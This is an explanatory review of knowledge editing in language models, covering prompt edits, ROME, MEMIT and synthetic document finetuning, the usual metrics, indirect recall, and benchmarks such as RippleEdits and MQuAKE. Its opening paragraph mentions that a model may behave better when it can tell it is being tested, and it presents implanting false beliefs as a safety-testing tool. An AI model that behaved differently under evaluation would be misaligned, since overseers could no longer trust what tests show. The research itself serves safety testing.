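# Knowledge edits in language models: indirect recall and sensitivity to later prompts

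## What is a knowledge edit, and what should it change?

A knowledge edit is a deliberate change that makes a language model treat a chosen claim as true. Developers want these edits because the world changes after training, models learn some things wrongly, and retraining a large model to change one fact costs too much. Researchers also implant false facts on purpose. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, give safety testing as a reason. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in use, so testers may want it to hold a false belief about its situation.

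In the field's standard example, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) changed a small set of GPT-J's six billion parameters so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When they then asked about travelling to the tower from Berlin, the edited model described a trip to Rome, although the edit itself contained nothing about travel. Much later research tries to establish how often an edit carries over in this way, and how often the model has only learned one new answer.

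### Text, weights and facts

A language model continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the weights and the prompt. The weights are numbers the model learns in training, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The prompt is the text the model has to continue, which can include a user's question, a developer's instructions and any accompanying documents. If the prompt is "The Space Needle is located in the city of", a GPT model continues with "Seattle". That word isn't in the prompt, so the answer must come from the weights.

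Researchers who study editing usually write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). To check whether a model has the fact, they turn the subject and relation into a prompt and look for the object in the continuation. An edit replaces only the object, and *MQUAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) writes this as (s, r, o → o*). If an edit changes "Paris" to "Rome", then "Rome" is the edit target and "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is the implanted fact. A direct question, such as "Where is the Eiffel Tower?", names the subject and asks for the edit target, in the words of the edit or in a paraphrase. An indirect question, such as "What language will I see on the street signs around the Eiffel Tower?", asks for something that depends on the implanted fact rather than for the fact itself.

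Triples suit facts about landmarks and birthplaces better than many other facts. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, cite a test item that gives "actor" as the profession of Tom Hanks, for whom a web search lists thirteen professions. They also object to the common practice of testing edits with false facts. Earlier work had found that falsehoods are easier to implant than mistakes are to correct, so a high score on false facts may overstate how well a method makes corrections, which is its real purpose. False facts are still useful in tests because a model that answers "Rome" is unlikely to have learned that in ordinary training.

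### Three ways to make an edit

The simplest edit is a sentence in the prompt, usually in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. It leaves the weights unchanged and lasts only while the text is there. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had another model write 20 system prompts, each as convincing as possible, and used the most effective one. The prompted model applied the false fact in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. Sutradhar and Roger found that when Qwen3-8B, a small open model, went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source.

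Locate-then-edit methods calculate a change to the model's weights. The best known are ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Meng and colleagues introduced ROME with the tower example. Its successor, MEMIT, handles thousands of facts at once, and AlphaEdit is more recent. These methods treat certain layers of the network as a store that returns information about a subject when the subject's name appears in the input. They calculate what the store would have to return for the model to output "Rome", then find a small weight change that produces it while changing the store's other contents as little as possible. The user supplies little more than one sentence for each fact.

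Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) takes more work. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and papers as if the implanted fact were true, and the developer trains the target model on them. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 such documents for one fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They wanted the implanted fact to behave like knowledge from ordinary training, and they call the degree to which it does so belief depth.

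### The standard metrics and their gaps

Whatever the method, papers usually report the same three numbers. Suppose there are N edits. Edit i has its own question x<sub>i</sub> and its target o<sub>i</sub>\*, a set P<sub>i</sub> of paraphrases of the question, and a set U<sub>i</sub> of unrelated questions. Write f(x) for the original model's answer to x, f′(x) for the edited model's answer, and 1[…] for a quantity that equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In the form that *MetaKE* (2026) uses, the metrics are averages over questions:

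$$\text{Efficacy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f'(x_i) = o_i^*\right]$$

$$\text{Generalisation} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{x \in P_i} \mathbf{1}\left[f'(x) = o_i^*\right]$$

$$\text{Specificity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|U_i|}\sum_{x \in U_i} \mathbf{1}\left[f'(x) = f(x)\right]$$

Efficacy is the share of edits for which the model answers the edit's own question with the edit target. Generalisation is the same measure for paraphrases of that question, and specificity is the share of unrelated questions that the model answers as it did before the edit.

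An edit can pass a test even if the model would rarely write the edit target. CounterFact, the dataset of false facts that Meng and colleagues built, counts an edit as a success when the new answer is more probable than the old one, and *FisherEdit* (2026) still scores edits by a similar comparison. An edit from "Paris" to "Rome" passes if the model gives "Rome" a probability of 2% and "Paris" 1%, even if it would almost always write something else. When answers have several tokens, many tests use teacher forcing. They feed the model the correct beginning of the answer and check only the next token, so an early mistake doesn't affect later tokens. When *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) let models write their answers freely, every method's score fell, and the weakest methods' scores fell most.

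Even at its strictest, efficacy tests only one wording, so a model can pass by memorising a string. Paraphrases rule this out, but they still name the tower and have "Rome" as the answer, so they don't test whether the model would use the fact for anything else. For example, Zhong and colleagues point out that a model that learns of a new British Prime Minister should also give a new answer about who is married to the Prime Minister. Some recent work, such as *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2026), therefore adds a fourth metric, portability, for questions one step of reasoning away from the edit.

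Specificity is the hardest of the three to measure well, because the result depends heavily on which questions count as unrelated. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) illustrates the metric with an edit about Superman's fictional universe and an unrelated question about baseball home runs, which few edits would affect. The unrelated questions in ZsRE, a common question-answering dataset, are similarly remote. On these, Meng and colleagues measured a specificity of 24.2% for GPT-2 XL before any edit and between 23.2% and 24.9% after edits by seven methods, so the score barely distinguishes the methods. CounterFact instead asks about neighbours, which are other subjects that share the old object. For the tower, these would be other sights in Paris. Plain finetuning of GPT-J on the new fact reached 100% efficacy, but the share of neighbour questions on which the model rated the old,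 correct answer more likely than the new one fell from 83.0% to 10.3%. After ROME edits, the share was 78.9%.

The neighbour test registers harm only when the edit target itself overtakes the right answer. If the edited model moved the Louvre to Lyon, and Lyon was not the edit target, the test would miss the error. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, found a more basic fault in ZsRE. Many papers compare the edited model's answers with the dataset's reference answers instead of with the model's own answers before the edit. The original Llama 3 8B agreed with those references on only about a third of the 2,000 questions they sampled. On the remaining two thirds, it still got 37.6% of answer tokens right under teacher forcing, largely because the start of a name makes the rest easy to guess, as with "Institute of Technology"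 after "Massachusetts".

The largest gap in the three metrics is that they don't test whether a model uses the edited fact when answering other questions, and better measurement would not close it. Suppose a filter added to an unedited model answers "Rome" to any request for the Eiffel Tower's location and leaves all other answers unchanged. The filtered model would score 100% on all three metrics, but it would still direct a traveller to Paris if asked how to get from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower.

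### Indirect recall and prompt sensitivity

The filter fails in two respects, and a good edit has to do better in both.

One is indirect recall, which means using the implanted fact to answer an indirect question. Some indirect questions require one further fact, such as which country Rome is in. Others require a chain of several facts, or pose a practical task that depends on the implanted fact without mentioning it, such as planning a week's holiday that includes the tower and the Colosseum.

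The other is prompt sensitivity, which is how much the model's answer changes, as it should, with the prompt's wording, evidence and framing. It takes three forms.

- The wording of the question can change what the right answer is. "Name a city where the Eiffel Tower is not" should not bring out "Rome", however strongly the edit ties the two names together.
- Unrelated surrounding text should make no difference. A paragraph about French cheese ahead of the question is no reason for reversion, the return to the answer that the model gave before the edit.
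- Relevant new evidence should make a difference. If the prompt contains a credible report that engineers took the tower back to Paris last month, a model that goes on answering "Rome" has stopped reading.

The last of these conflicts with another goal, that an edit should hold up when challenged. Slocum and colleagues count it in an edit's favour when the implanted fact survives hostile argument. That is right for many uses, but an edit that survived every argument and every document would make the model worse at its ordinary work. One reasonable way to judge how much resistance is proper is to run the same tests on a control fact, one that the model learned in ordinary training. If one news report changes an unedited model's answer about where the Colosseum is, a similar report should change an edited model's answer about the tower about as easily.

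### Moved there, or built there?

Both requirements assume that somebody knows the right answers. Determining them is not straightforward for the tower, because "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is consistent with more than one history.

| Question | If the tower moved from Paris | If builders put it up in Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is it in today? | Italy | Italy |
| What language is on the signs nearby? | Italian | Italian |
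| Where did it stand in 1900? | Paris | Rome |
| Could visitors to the 1889 World's Fair in Paris climb it? | Yes | No |
| Did it ever stand on the Champ de Mars? | Yes | No |

If a model answers "Paris" to the third question, we can't tell from the answer alone whether it ignored the edit or applied it sensibly by assuming a move. An edit that doesn't specify what happened therefore supports only questions like the first two, which have the same answer under each possible history. Asking the others requires first specifying what happened.

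*EVEDIT* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the difficulty in logical terms, with Tokyo in place of Rome. Before the edit, the model's facts include that Rome is in Italy and that the Eiffel Tower is in France. Neither fact alone contradicts the edit, which places the tower in Rome, but keeping both would put the tower in two countries. Dropping the second fact puts the tower in Italy, while dropping the first puts Rome in France. Nearly everyone would drop the second, but nothing in the edited triple requires it. The paper calls the old facts that stay fixed during an edit the "deduction anchor". If the anchor is empty, nothing follows from the edit except paraphrases of it. If the anchor contains every old fact that the edit does not directly contradict, the result is inconsistent, and in classical logic any statement follows from an inconsistency.

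Philosophers call this the problem of belief revision, or how a rational agent should take in information that conflicts with what it already believes. Hase and colleagues draw on David Lewis's proposal to pick the possible world most similar to the actual one, and argue that similarity is often not enough to decide between worlds. For example, it doesn't determine where the British Prime Minister would live if not at 10 Downing Street. Placing the tower in Rome raises the same problem. Supposing that it was moved there preserves more than a century of Parisian history, but requires a colossal engineering project that left no trace in the model's training data. Supposing that it was built there avoids the project but rewrites the history. Hase and colleagues add that an edit normally comes without a source. This matters for prompt sensitivity because the weight a later document deserves depends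 on how good the grounds for the edit were.

The usual remedy is to supply the missing context. Slocum and colleagues start each SDF edit from a several-paragraph description of a world in which the implanted fact is true. The *EVEDIT* benchmark replaces the bare fact with an account of an event, and includes questions that the account does not settle, for which the correct answer is "I don't know". Llama 2 7B answered related questions with more certainty when its prompt contained the event than when it contained only the fact, though a more certain answer is not necessarily correct.

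*From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect. In its example, the tower is dismantled and moved to Rome under a diplomatic agreement. Li and colleagues placed the new answer at the start of an unedited model's reply and let the model continue. Qwen 2.5 7B then contradicted that answer in 95.6% of cases, but in only 6.6% when the prompt included an account of how the change came about. They conclude that isolated facts clash with the rest of what a model has learned. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because an unedited model is likely to correct a false sentence, and the account added text in favour of the new answer as well as an explanation. Testing a passage of equal length that only repeated the new fact would help to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the extra text.

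## Why can an edited model answer the direct question and miss an indirect one?

A full account of how the tower came to Rome determines which answers are right, but whether an edited model gives them depends on how the edit changed its weights. ROME is the easiest method to follow because it changes a single matrix, using a formula short enough to work through by hand. The formula also predicts which indirect questions the model will tend to get wrong.

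### Finding a place to edit

GPT and Llama models are transformers, which turn each token of the prompt into a vector (a long list of numbers) and revise the vectors layer by layer. In each layer, attention copies information only from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the final token's vector.

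Meng and colleagues devised causal tracing to find out which vectors carry a fact. The procedure runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. The clean run saves every vector.
2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens at the start, so that the prompt no longer identifies the building.
3. The restored run adds the noise again but puts back one saved vector, at one token and one layer. The experimenter then checks how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

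The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. The MLPs accounted for most of this recovery. Restoring an MLP's output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers, one of which ROME edits, retrieve stored properties of the subject once its name is complete, and that attention in later layers carries the relevant part to the end of the prompt.

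### The key, the value and the update

The last matrix in an MLP, W, maps a vector k to a vector v = Wk. ROME treats this step as a lookup, where k is a key that represents the subject and v is the value stored under that key. An edit changes W so that the key maps to a new value.

To compute the key k\*, ROME runs the model on the subject's name 50 times, each time after a random opening of 2 to 10 tokens. It then averages the keys at the name's last token, because the words before the name affect the key.

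ROME finds the value by searching for an output v\* that would make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Rome" if the MLP produced it at the word "Tower". A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "The Eiffel Tower is a" close to what they were, so that the model still treats the Eiffel Tower as a tower. The weights stay fixed during this search.

ROME then changes W as follows:

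$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v^* - Wk^*}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*}$$

Here C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys that the model produces on a sample of Wikipedia text. C measures how heavily ordinary text uses each direction in the space of keys, and C⁻¹ turns the update away from the most used directions. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* cancels the denominator and leaves v\*. Of all the matrices that send k\* to v\*, this one has the smallest squared error on the other stored pairs.

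A little algebra gives the edit's effect on any other key k:

$$\hat{W}k = Wk + \beta(k)\,(v^* - Wk^*), \qquad \beta(k) = \frac{k^{*\top} C^{-1} k}{k^{*\top} C^{-1} k^*}$$

Every input to the edited layer receives the same change, scaled by β. β is 1 for k\* and 0 for a key that has no overlap with it. The edit therefore helps with an indirect question only if the question produces a key with a large enough β at that layer.

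The later methods keep this design. MEMIT spreads the update over several layers. AlphaEdit adds a constraint that the change Δ must have no effect on a set of keys K₀, which represent knowledge worth preserving. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes this constraint as ΔK₀ = 0. The algebra implies, though the paper doesn't test this, that the constraint can also stop an edit from spreading where it should. If the key for another name for the subject is a linear combination of the keys in K₀, the edit does nothing for that name.

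ROME's original code differs slightly from the published formula. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the code used the averaged key in some places and the key from the bare prompt in others. This mixture makes the edit exact for the bare prompt but only approximate for the average. Its denominator also measures the overlap between the two keys, so the update can become enormous when that overlap is small. This probably explains why certain single edits left models repeating one word. Using the averaged key throughout raised GPT-J's score on paraphrases from 96.3% to 99.1% and lowered efficacy from 99.9% to 99.7%. The correction makes the edits safer, but the key still comes from the subject's name.

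### A worked example

Suppose an edit is meant to make a model treat French as Jeff Bezos's native language, and a user then asks about "the founder of Amazon". The numbers in this example are invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, every vector has two entries and C is the identity matrix, so it drops out of the formula.

Let the key for "Jeff Bezos" be k\* = (1, 0) and the key for "the founder of Amazon" be k = (0.2, 0.98). Both have a length of about 1, so β(k) is simply their cosine, a measure of how far two vectors point the same way, which here is 0.2. In the layer's output, let the first entry count in favour of "English" and the second in favour of "French". Before the edit, both keys produce (4, 0). The edit sets v\* = (0, 5), so Λ = (−4, 5) and the change to the matrix is

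$$\Lambda k^{*\top} = \begin{pmatrix} -4 & 0 \\ 5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

For "Jeff Bezos", the output becomes (4, 0) + (−4, 5) = (0, 5), and the model answers "French". For "the founder of Amazon", it becomes (4, 0) + (−0.8, 1) = (3.2, 1). The description gets only a fifth of the change, so the model still answers "English" by a wide margin.

With these numbers, the answer switches only for keys with β above 4/9 (about 0.44). A stronger edit would lower this threshold. If v\* were (0, 20), the description's output would be (3.2, 4), and the model would answer "French" there too. But it would also answer "French" for any unrelated English speaker whose key had a cosine of 0.2 with that of Bezos. Strengthening the edit extends it to more descriptions of the right person, but also to more of the wrong people.

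### Other names for the subject

Real keys for the same subject can overlap little. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured a normalised β in Llama 2 7B, equal to 1 for the original key. When they rephrased the subject, for example from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia", β generally fell below 0.4, and sometimes to the level of a random key. When they placed 512 tokens of unrelated text before the prompt, β ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. ROME's success rate was 100% with the original wording, 89.8% after the long passage and 61.0% with a rephrased subject. More than half the rephrasings still worked, which suggests that v\* often overshoots, as the forceful edit in the example does.

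Yan and colleagues also trained an add-on that moves the keys of a subject's other names towards k\*. ROME's success rose from 62.6% to 75.5% on rephrasings that were not in the add-on's training data, while the share of related facts left intact fell from 96.1% to 94.6%. This is better evidence for the key account than the similarity scores alone, because changing the keys changed the outcome. Keys for different subjects can also be too similar. The key for "Michael Jordan" closely matched that of a passage about career assists ending in "Kobe", so editing a fact about one basketball player could affect the model's output about another.

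Informal tests in 2022, mostly on GPT-2 with some on GPT-J, had already shown the pattern. After an edit that changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English, the model answered English when the prompt named her and French when it described her by one of her films. An edit that tied Jeff Bezos to French worked whenever his name appeared, but not when the prompt used "founder of Amazon" instead. An edit to what "cheese" is made from had no effect on "fromage", but it sometimes changed the answers for "cheddar", "feta" and "gouda". The tests used only a handful of prompts on small models, and the results varied with the wording. They are more consistent with a method that acts on nearby keys than with one that changes a concept.

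The standard paraphrase test does not detect failures on indirect questions, because CounterFact's paraphrases keep the subject's exact name and so produce nearly the same key as the edit's own prompt.

### Reversed questions and words after the name

An edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome takes effect only after the words "Eiffel Tower" have appeared, either in the prompt or in the model's own output. The question "Which famous tower stands in Rome?" doesn't contain those words, and the key at "Rome" represents the city, so it doesn't trigger the edit. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME changes an association in only one direction, so changing both directions takes two edits. In the 2022 tests, an edited model given a description of a famous tower in Rome continued with the Colosseum, and when the prompt mentioned Paris, it still produced the Eiffel Tower.

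Because attention only looks back, nothing after the subject's name can change the key at the name's last token. "The Eiffel Tower is located in", "The Eiffel Tower is not located in" and "The Eiffel Tower was designed by" produce the same key at that token, so the edited layer outputs the same new value for each. It is uncertain how well later layers compensate for this. Ordinary facts face the same constraint, since the model has to retrieve information about the tower before it reads the question. But training has shaped ordinary values to serve many questions, whereas ROME optimises v\* for one question, with a penalty to protect the description of what the subject is. Such a value could plausibly push "Rome" into answers where it doesn't belong.

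### Questions that take two steps

The question about street signs near the Eiffel Tower activates the edited key, but the model then has to get from Rome to Italy and from Italy to Italian. Other indirect questions don't name the subject, so the model has to work it out. The timing of these steps adds to the difficulty.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, describe an edit that changes the capital of Spain to Hartford. The edited model gives "Hartford" when asked for Spain's capital, but still gives "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship. To see why, they converted the vectors at every layer of an unedited GPT-J into word probabilities. In two-step questions like this one, the intermediate entity (Spain) was most visible at the last token in layers 15 to 17, and the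 final answer in layers 21 to 24. Suppressing the signal for the intermediate entity in layers 17 to 19 lowered the probability of the right answer, while suppressing an unrelated word did not.

ROME usually edits layer 6 of GPT-J, and MEMIT edits layers 4 to 9. By the time the model has identified the country as Spain, the computation has passed the edited layers and cannot return to them for that token. The later layers still hold "Madrid", so the model answers "Madrid".

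This account predicts that accuracy will depend heavily on where the edited fact falls in the chain. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern when they tested PMET, an editor in the same family as MEMIT. When the edited fact came first, as in a question about the mayor of Spain's capital, the edited model answered 64.3% of questions correctly. When it came second, the model answered 2.9% correctly. The unedited model scored 50.6% and 41.7% on the two groups, so the second group was not much harder before editing.

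Editing deeper layers as well as the early ones, using two-step prompts, raised multi-step accuracy on a test subset from 15.9% to 28.4%. Using two-step prompts to edit only the early layers gave 15.1%, and editing deeper layers with ordinary one-step prompts gave 17.7%, so most of the gain required both changes. The result supports the timing explanation, but the training prompts came from the same collection of facts as the test questions and may have resembled them.

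*Hopping Too Late* (2024) points to a similar bottleneck in unedited models. Lower layers resolve the first step, and upper layers use the result for the second. A model can fail because it finds the intermediate entity only in layers that no longer hold the fact it needs next. Feeding a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one often produced the right answer. An edit confined to a few early layers makes this weakness worse.

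Getting GPT-J to write out its reasoning helped only a little, even though this should put "Spain" in the text and pass it through every layer again. On questions where the edited fact was not the first step, PMET's score rose from 6.5% to 11.9%. With the same kind of prompt, the unedited model scored 47.3% on the old versions of those questions. Late lookup therefore can't be the only problem. The edit may also produce too weak a signal, even when the key is right. *CaKE* (2025) traced an edit that gave the baseball player Eddie Mathews British citizenship, using a question whose answer was London. The signal for the intermediate entity, the United Kingdom, was much weaker after AlphaEdit or MEMIT than in a model trained on multi-step questions. This is a single case, but it shows how a model could have the edited fact available and fail to carry it to the next step.

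### Why some related facts change and others don't

Keys and layers explain particular failures. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for one number that would predict, for any pair of facts, whether an edit to one carries over to the other. They proposed gradient similarity. The gradient of a fact lists, for every weight in the model, how much a small increase in that weight would raise the probability of the fact's answer. If x is the edited fact, with question q<sub>x</sub> and answer a<sub>x</sub>, and y is a related fact, then

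$$\text{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\; \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

where θ stands for the weights. A small change to the weights that follows one gradient also raises the other answer if the two lists point the same way.

Gradient similarity is closely related to key similarity. For one token passing through the matrix W, the gradient is a product gkᵀ, where k is the key and g is the direction in which the output should move. The cosine between two such gradients equals cos(g, g′) × cos(k, k′), so gradient similarity depends on the similarity of the two facts' keys and of the output changes they require. This identity holds for a single token and layer, whereas Qin and colleagues use the gradients of the whole model.

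The researchers edited GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B with ROME and MEMIT, then tested them on RippleEdits, a benchmark of facts that should or shouldn't change after an edit. For facts that should change, they found correlations of up to 0.85 between gradient similarity and success. The points fell into two clusters, which they attributed to successful and failed edits. Two well-separated clusters can produce a high correlation even if gradient similarity barely predicts success within either one. For facts that should stay the same, they found no significant correlation. They make no claim about cause.

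After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked what language he speaks. The edit's gradient was more similar to the gradient for that wrong answer than to the gradient for "Arabic". In Baichuan, a model trained on Chinese and English, the same fact in the two languages had a gradient similarity near zero, and edits rarely carried over from one to the other, much as "cheese" did not affect "fromage". The paper's abstract also attributes failures on negated questions to very low similarity, but its own results report very high similarity there. The results make more sense, because if similarity predicts that an edit will spread, it will do so whether or not the edit should spread.

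Two papers from 2026 tested the idea further, with mixed results. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly edits disturb facts they weren't meant to change, using five editors on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. Gradient similarity had a rank correlation of 0.31 to 0.69 with the size of the disturbance. The cosine between the two facts' vectors, taken at the last token of the subject in the last of the layers thought to store facts, is a simpler measure and had a higher correlation, 0.70 to 0.92. Those vectors are closely related to the keys, so the result supports the idea that edits spread through overlapping keys. The correlations are probably higher than they would be for random pairs of facts, because Baser and colleagues chose pairs to cover a wide range of disturbances. A large disturbance also doesn't mean that the model gives the correct new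 answer.

Huang and colleagues checked whether the new answers were correct. They divided edits to GPT-J into thirds by similarity and compared five editors. For most editors, higher gradient similarity went with more correct updates to related facts, and had a weaker link with unwanted changes. Unwanted changes also rose as keys got closer, but correct updates were most common at moderate closeness and could fall when keys were very close. A possible reason, based on the formula, is that a matrix cannot send two nearly identical keys to two very different values without a very large change. This makes it hard to give the edited fact and its neighbour different new answers when their keys are nearly the same. The results are correlational, as Huang and colleagues say, but they help explain why making edits spread further does not by itself improve indirect recall.

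### Does causal tracing find the right layer?

ROME's inventors used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit, so an edit would seem to overwrite the old fact where the model stores it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this idea one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, ran causal tracing on each, and made ROME edits at nine different layers. If edits work by overwriting, they should work best at the layers where tracing shows the strongest effect for that fact.

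Edits were not more successful where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, yet edits at layer 6 still achieved 99% of the largest possible gain in the new answer's probability. The findings held for other editing methods, for GPT-2 XL and for scores on paraphrases and neighbours.

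Most of the variance behind the 94.7% figure must come from edits failing at the last layer, because average success was above 96% at every other layer. The figure therefore doesn't show that choosing among the other layers matters much. With success so near the maximum, there was also little variation left for tracing to predict. The stronger evidence against overwriting is that edits succeed at almost any layer, including layers far from where tracing places the fact.

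Tracing supports part of ROME's design. Hase and colleagues accept that it helped reveal the role of MLPs at the subject's last token, and ROME works better there than at other tokens. Meng and colleagues also compared averages over many facts, and on GPT-2 XL the layers where edits generalised best matched those with strong tracing effects. An average over facts can be a reasonable guide to a default layer without showing where any particular fact is.

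Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer overrides what other layers contribute. Yan and colleagues reach a compatible view from the algebra: an edit adds a new value that outweighs the old one without removing it. If so, a question that names the tower retrieves the new value, which outweighs "Paris", while a question that reaches the fact by another route still retrieves "Paris". This would also explain how editing the wrong layer can give near-perfect efficacy while the model still answers "Madrid" to the question about Picasso. Hase and colleagues scored only direct questions and neighbours, so their result doesn't show whether an edit made where tracing finds the fact would do better on indirect questions.

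## How do benchmarks test indirect recall, and how do edited models score?

To test indirect recall, researchers have to work out which other answers an edit should change and check that the model had learned enough to get them right. Later tests follow the approach of two 2023 benchmarks, RippleEdits and MQuAKE. RippleEdits tests facts closely related to the edited one, and MQuAKE tests questions that take several steps to answer, with the edited fact needed along the way. The scores in the original papers come from models now several generations old, but researchers still use the questions.

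### Facts around the edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built the RippleEdits benchmark from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples. The abstract lists 5,000 edits, but the paper's breakdown adds up to 4,000. Half are real facts that had recently entered Wikidata. The rest are false facts, 1,000 about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 about popular ones. Each edit has about 19 to 27 questions on average, grouped under six criteria. In the running example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

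| Criterion | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Prince is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson include Carminowe |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
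| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

The last two rows test whether the edit leaves other facts unchanged, and the other four test whether it changes the answers that depend on it. An average over all six therefore mixes indirect recall with damage to other facts. Which facts should change is also debatable. Cohen and colleagues treat Prince's mother as a fact that should stay the same, yet one of their rules for generating questions infers a person's mother from the mother of a sibling.

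Before scoring, the researchers drop every edit that fails on the direct question, and every question that depends on other facts the model didn't know before the edit. For example, they check that the model can name a woman's children before they test whether making her someone's mother gives that person new siblings. This filter removes many failures unrelated to editing, but it also leaves different questions for different models. For edits about random subjects, an average of 33% of the questions remained for GPT-2 XL and 74% for GPT-3.

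The three weight editors in the study were ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a separate network to turn a gradient into a weight change. Their average scores were between 38% and 66%, although every edit in the test had already passed the direct question. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 37.9% and 37.7% on the two kinds of composition and 26.5% on logical generalisation. MEND scored higher on logical generalisation (39.1%) but much lower on composition (17.0% and 13.6%). Logical generalisation was harder for popular subjects. ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because more facts depend on a popular subject.

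Edited models handled aliases well, with at least 86.8% correct in every setting. This seems to conflict with Yan and colleagues' finding that ROME often fails when the prompt rephrases the subject. The filter may explain part of the difference, since it keeps only aliases that the model already connected with the right answer.

Putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that", without changing the weights, gave the best overall results. This beat ROME by more than 10 percentage points on GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) and by 29 points on LLaMA (7 billion parameters). The model can attend to a fact in the prompt at every layer, so it can still use the fact after the early layer where an edit would act.

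Cohen and colleagues also read 200 failures for each of several combinations of model and method. When LLaMA failed after a ROME edit, it gave the old answer only 20.5% of the time. In 45% of cases it declined to answer, with words such as "unknown", and in 34.5% it produced a wrong name or unrelated text. When it was given the new fact in the prompt instead, it declined in 71% of its failures. So a failed indirect question usually doesn't mean that the old fact is intact. Some of the refusals may be reasonable, because a prompt that only asks the model to imagine a new sibling leaves much about the family unspecified.

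### Chains of two to four facts

Zhong and colleagues built MQuAKE by joining triples into chains, where the object of one fact is the subject of the next. Each fact in a chain is called a hop. They kept a chain only if GPT-J could recall every fact in it, then changed one or more of the objects and followed the resulting chain to its new answer.

One two-hop question asks for the head of state of the country where Fernando Santos, a football coach, holds citizenship. Santos is Portuguese, so the original answer is Marcelo Rebelo de Sousa. Two edits make Santos a citizen of the United Kingdom and Emmerson Mnangagwa the British head of state, so the right answer becomes Mnangagwa. A model would answer "Elizabeth II" if it used only the first edit, and still "Marcelo Rebelo de Sousa" if it used only the second.

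After ROME edits, GPT-J answered 88.3% of questions about the edited facts, but only 7.4% of the chained questions. The scoring was generous, since one right answer among a case's three phrasings was enough. The unedited model scored only 40.5% on the original chains, even though they were built from facts it knew. If GPT-J chained new facts no better than old ones, most of the gap between 88.3% and 7.4% would have existed even with a perfect edit. The fall from 40.5% to 7.4% is therefore a better measure of what went wrong with editing.

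### Errors in the answers

Many papers use a sample of 3,000 MQuAKE cases to save computation. *DeepEdit* (2024) reports that 998 of these cases had wrong reference answers when a model received the edits from all the cases together. Each answer assumed that only its own case's edits applied. For instance, if another case gave the United Kingdom a different head of state, "Mnangagwa" would no longer be the right answer about Santos, and a system that applied every edit correctly would be marked wrong.

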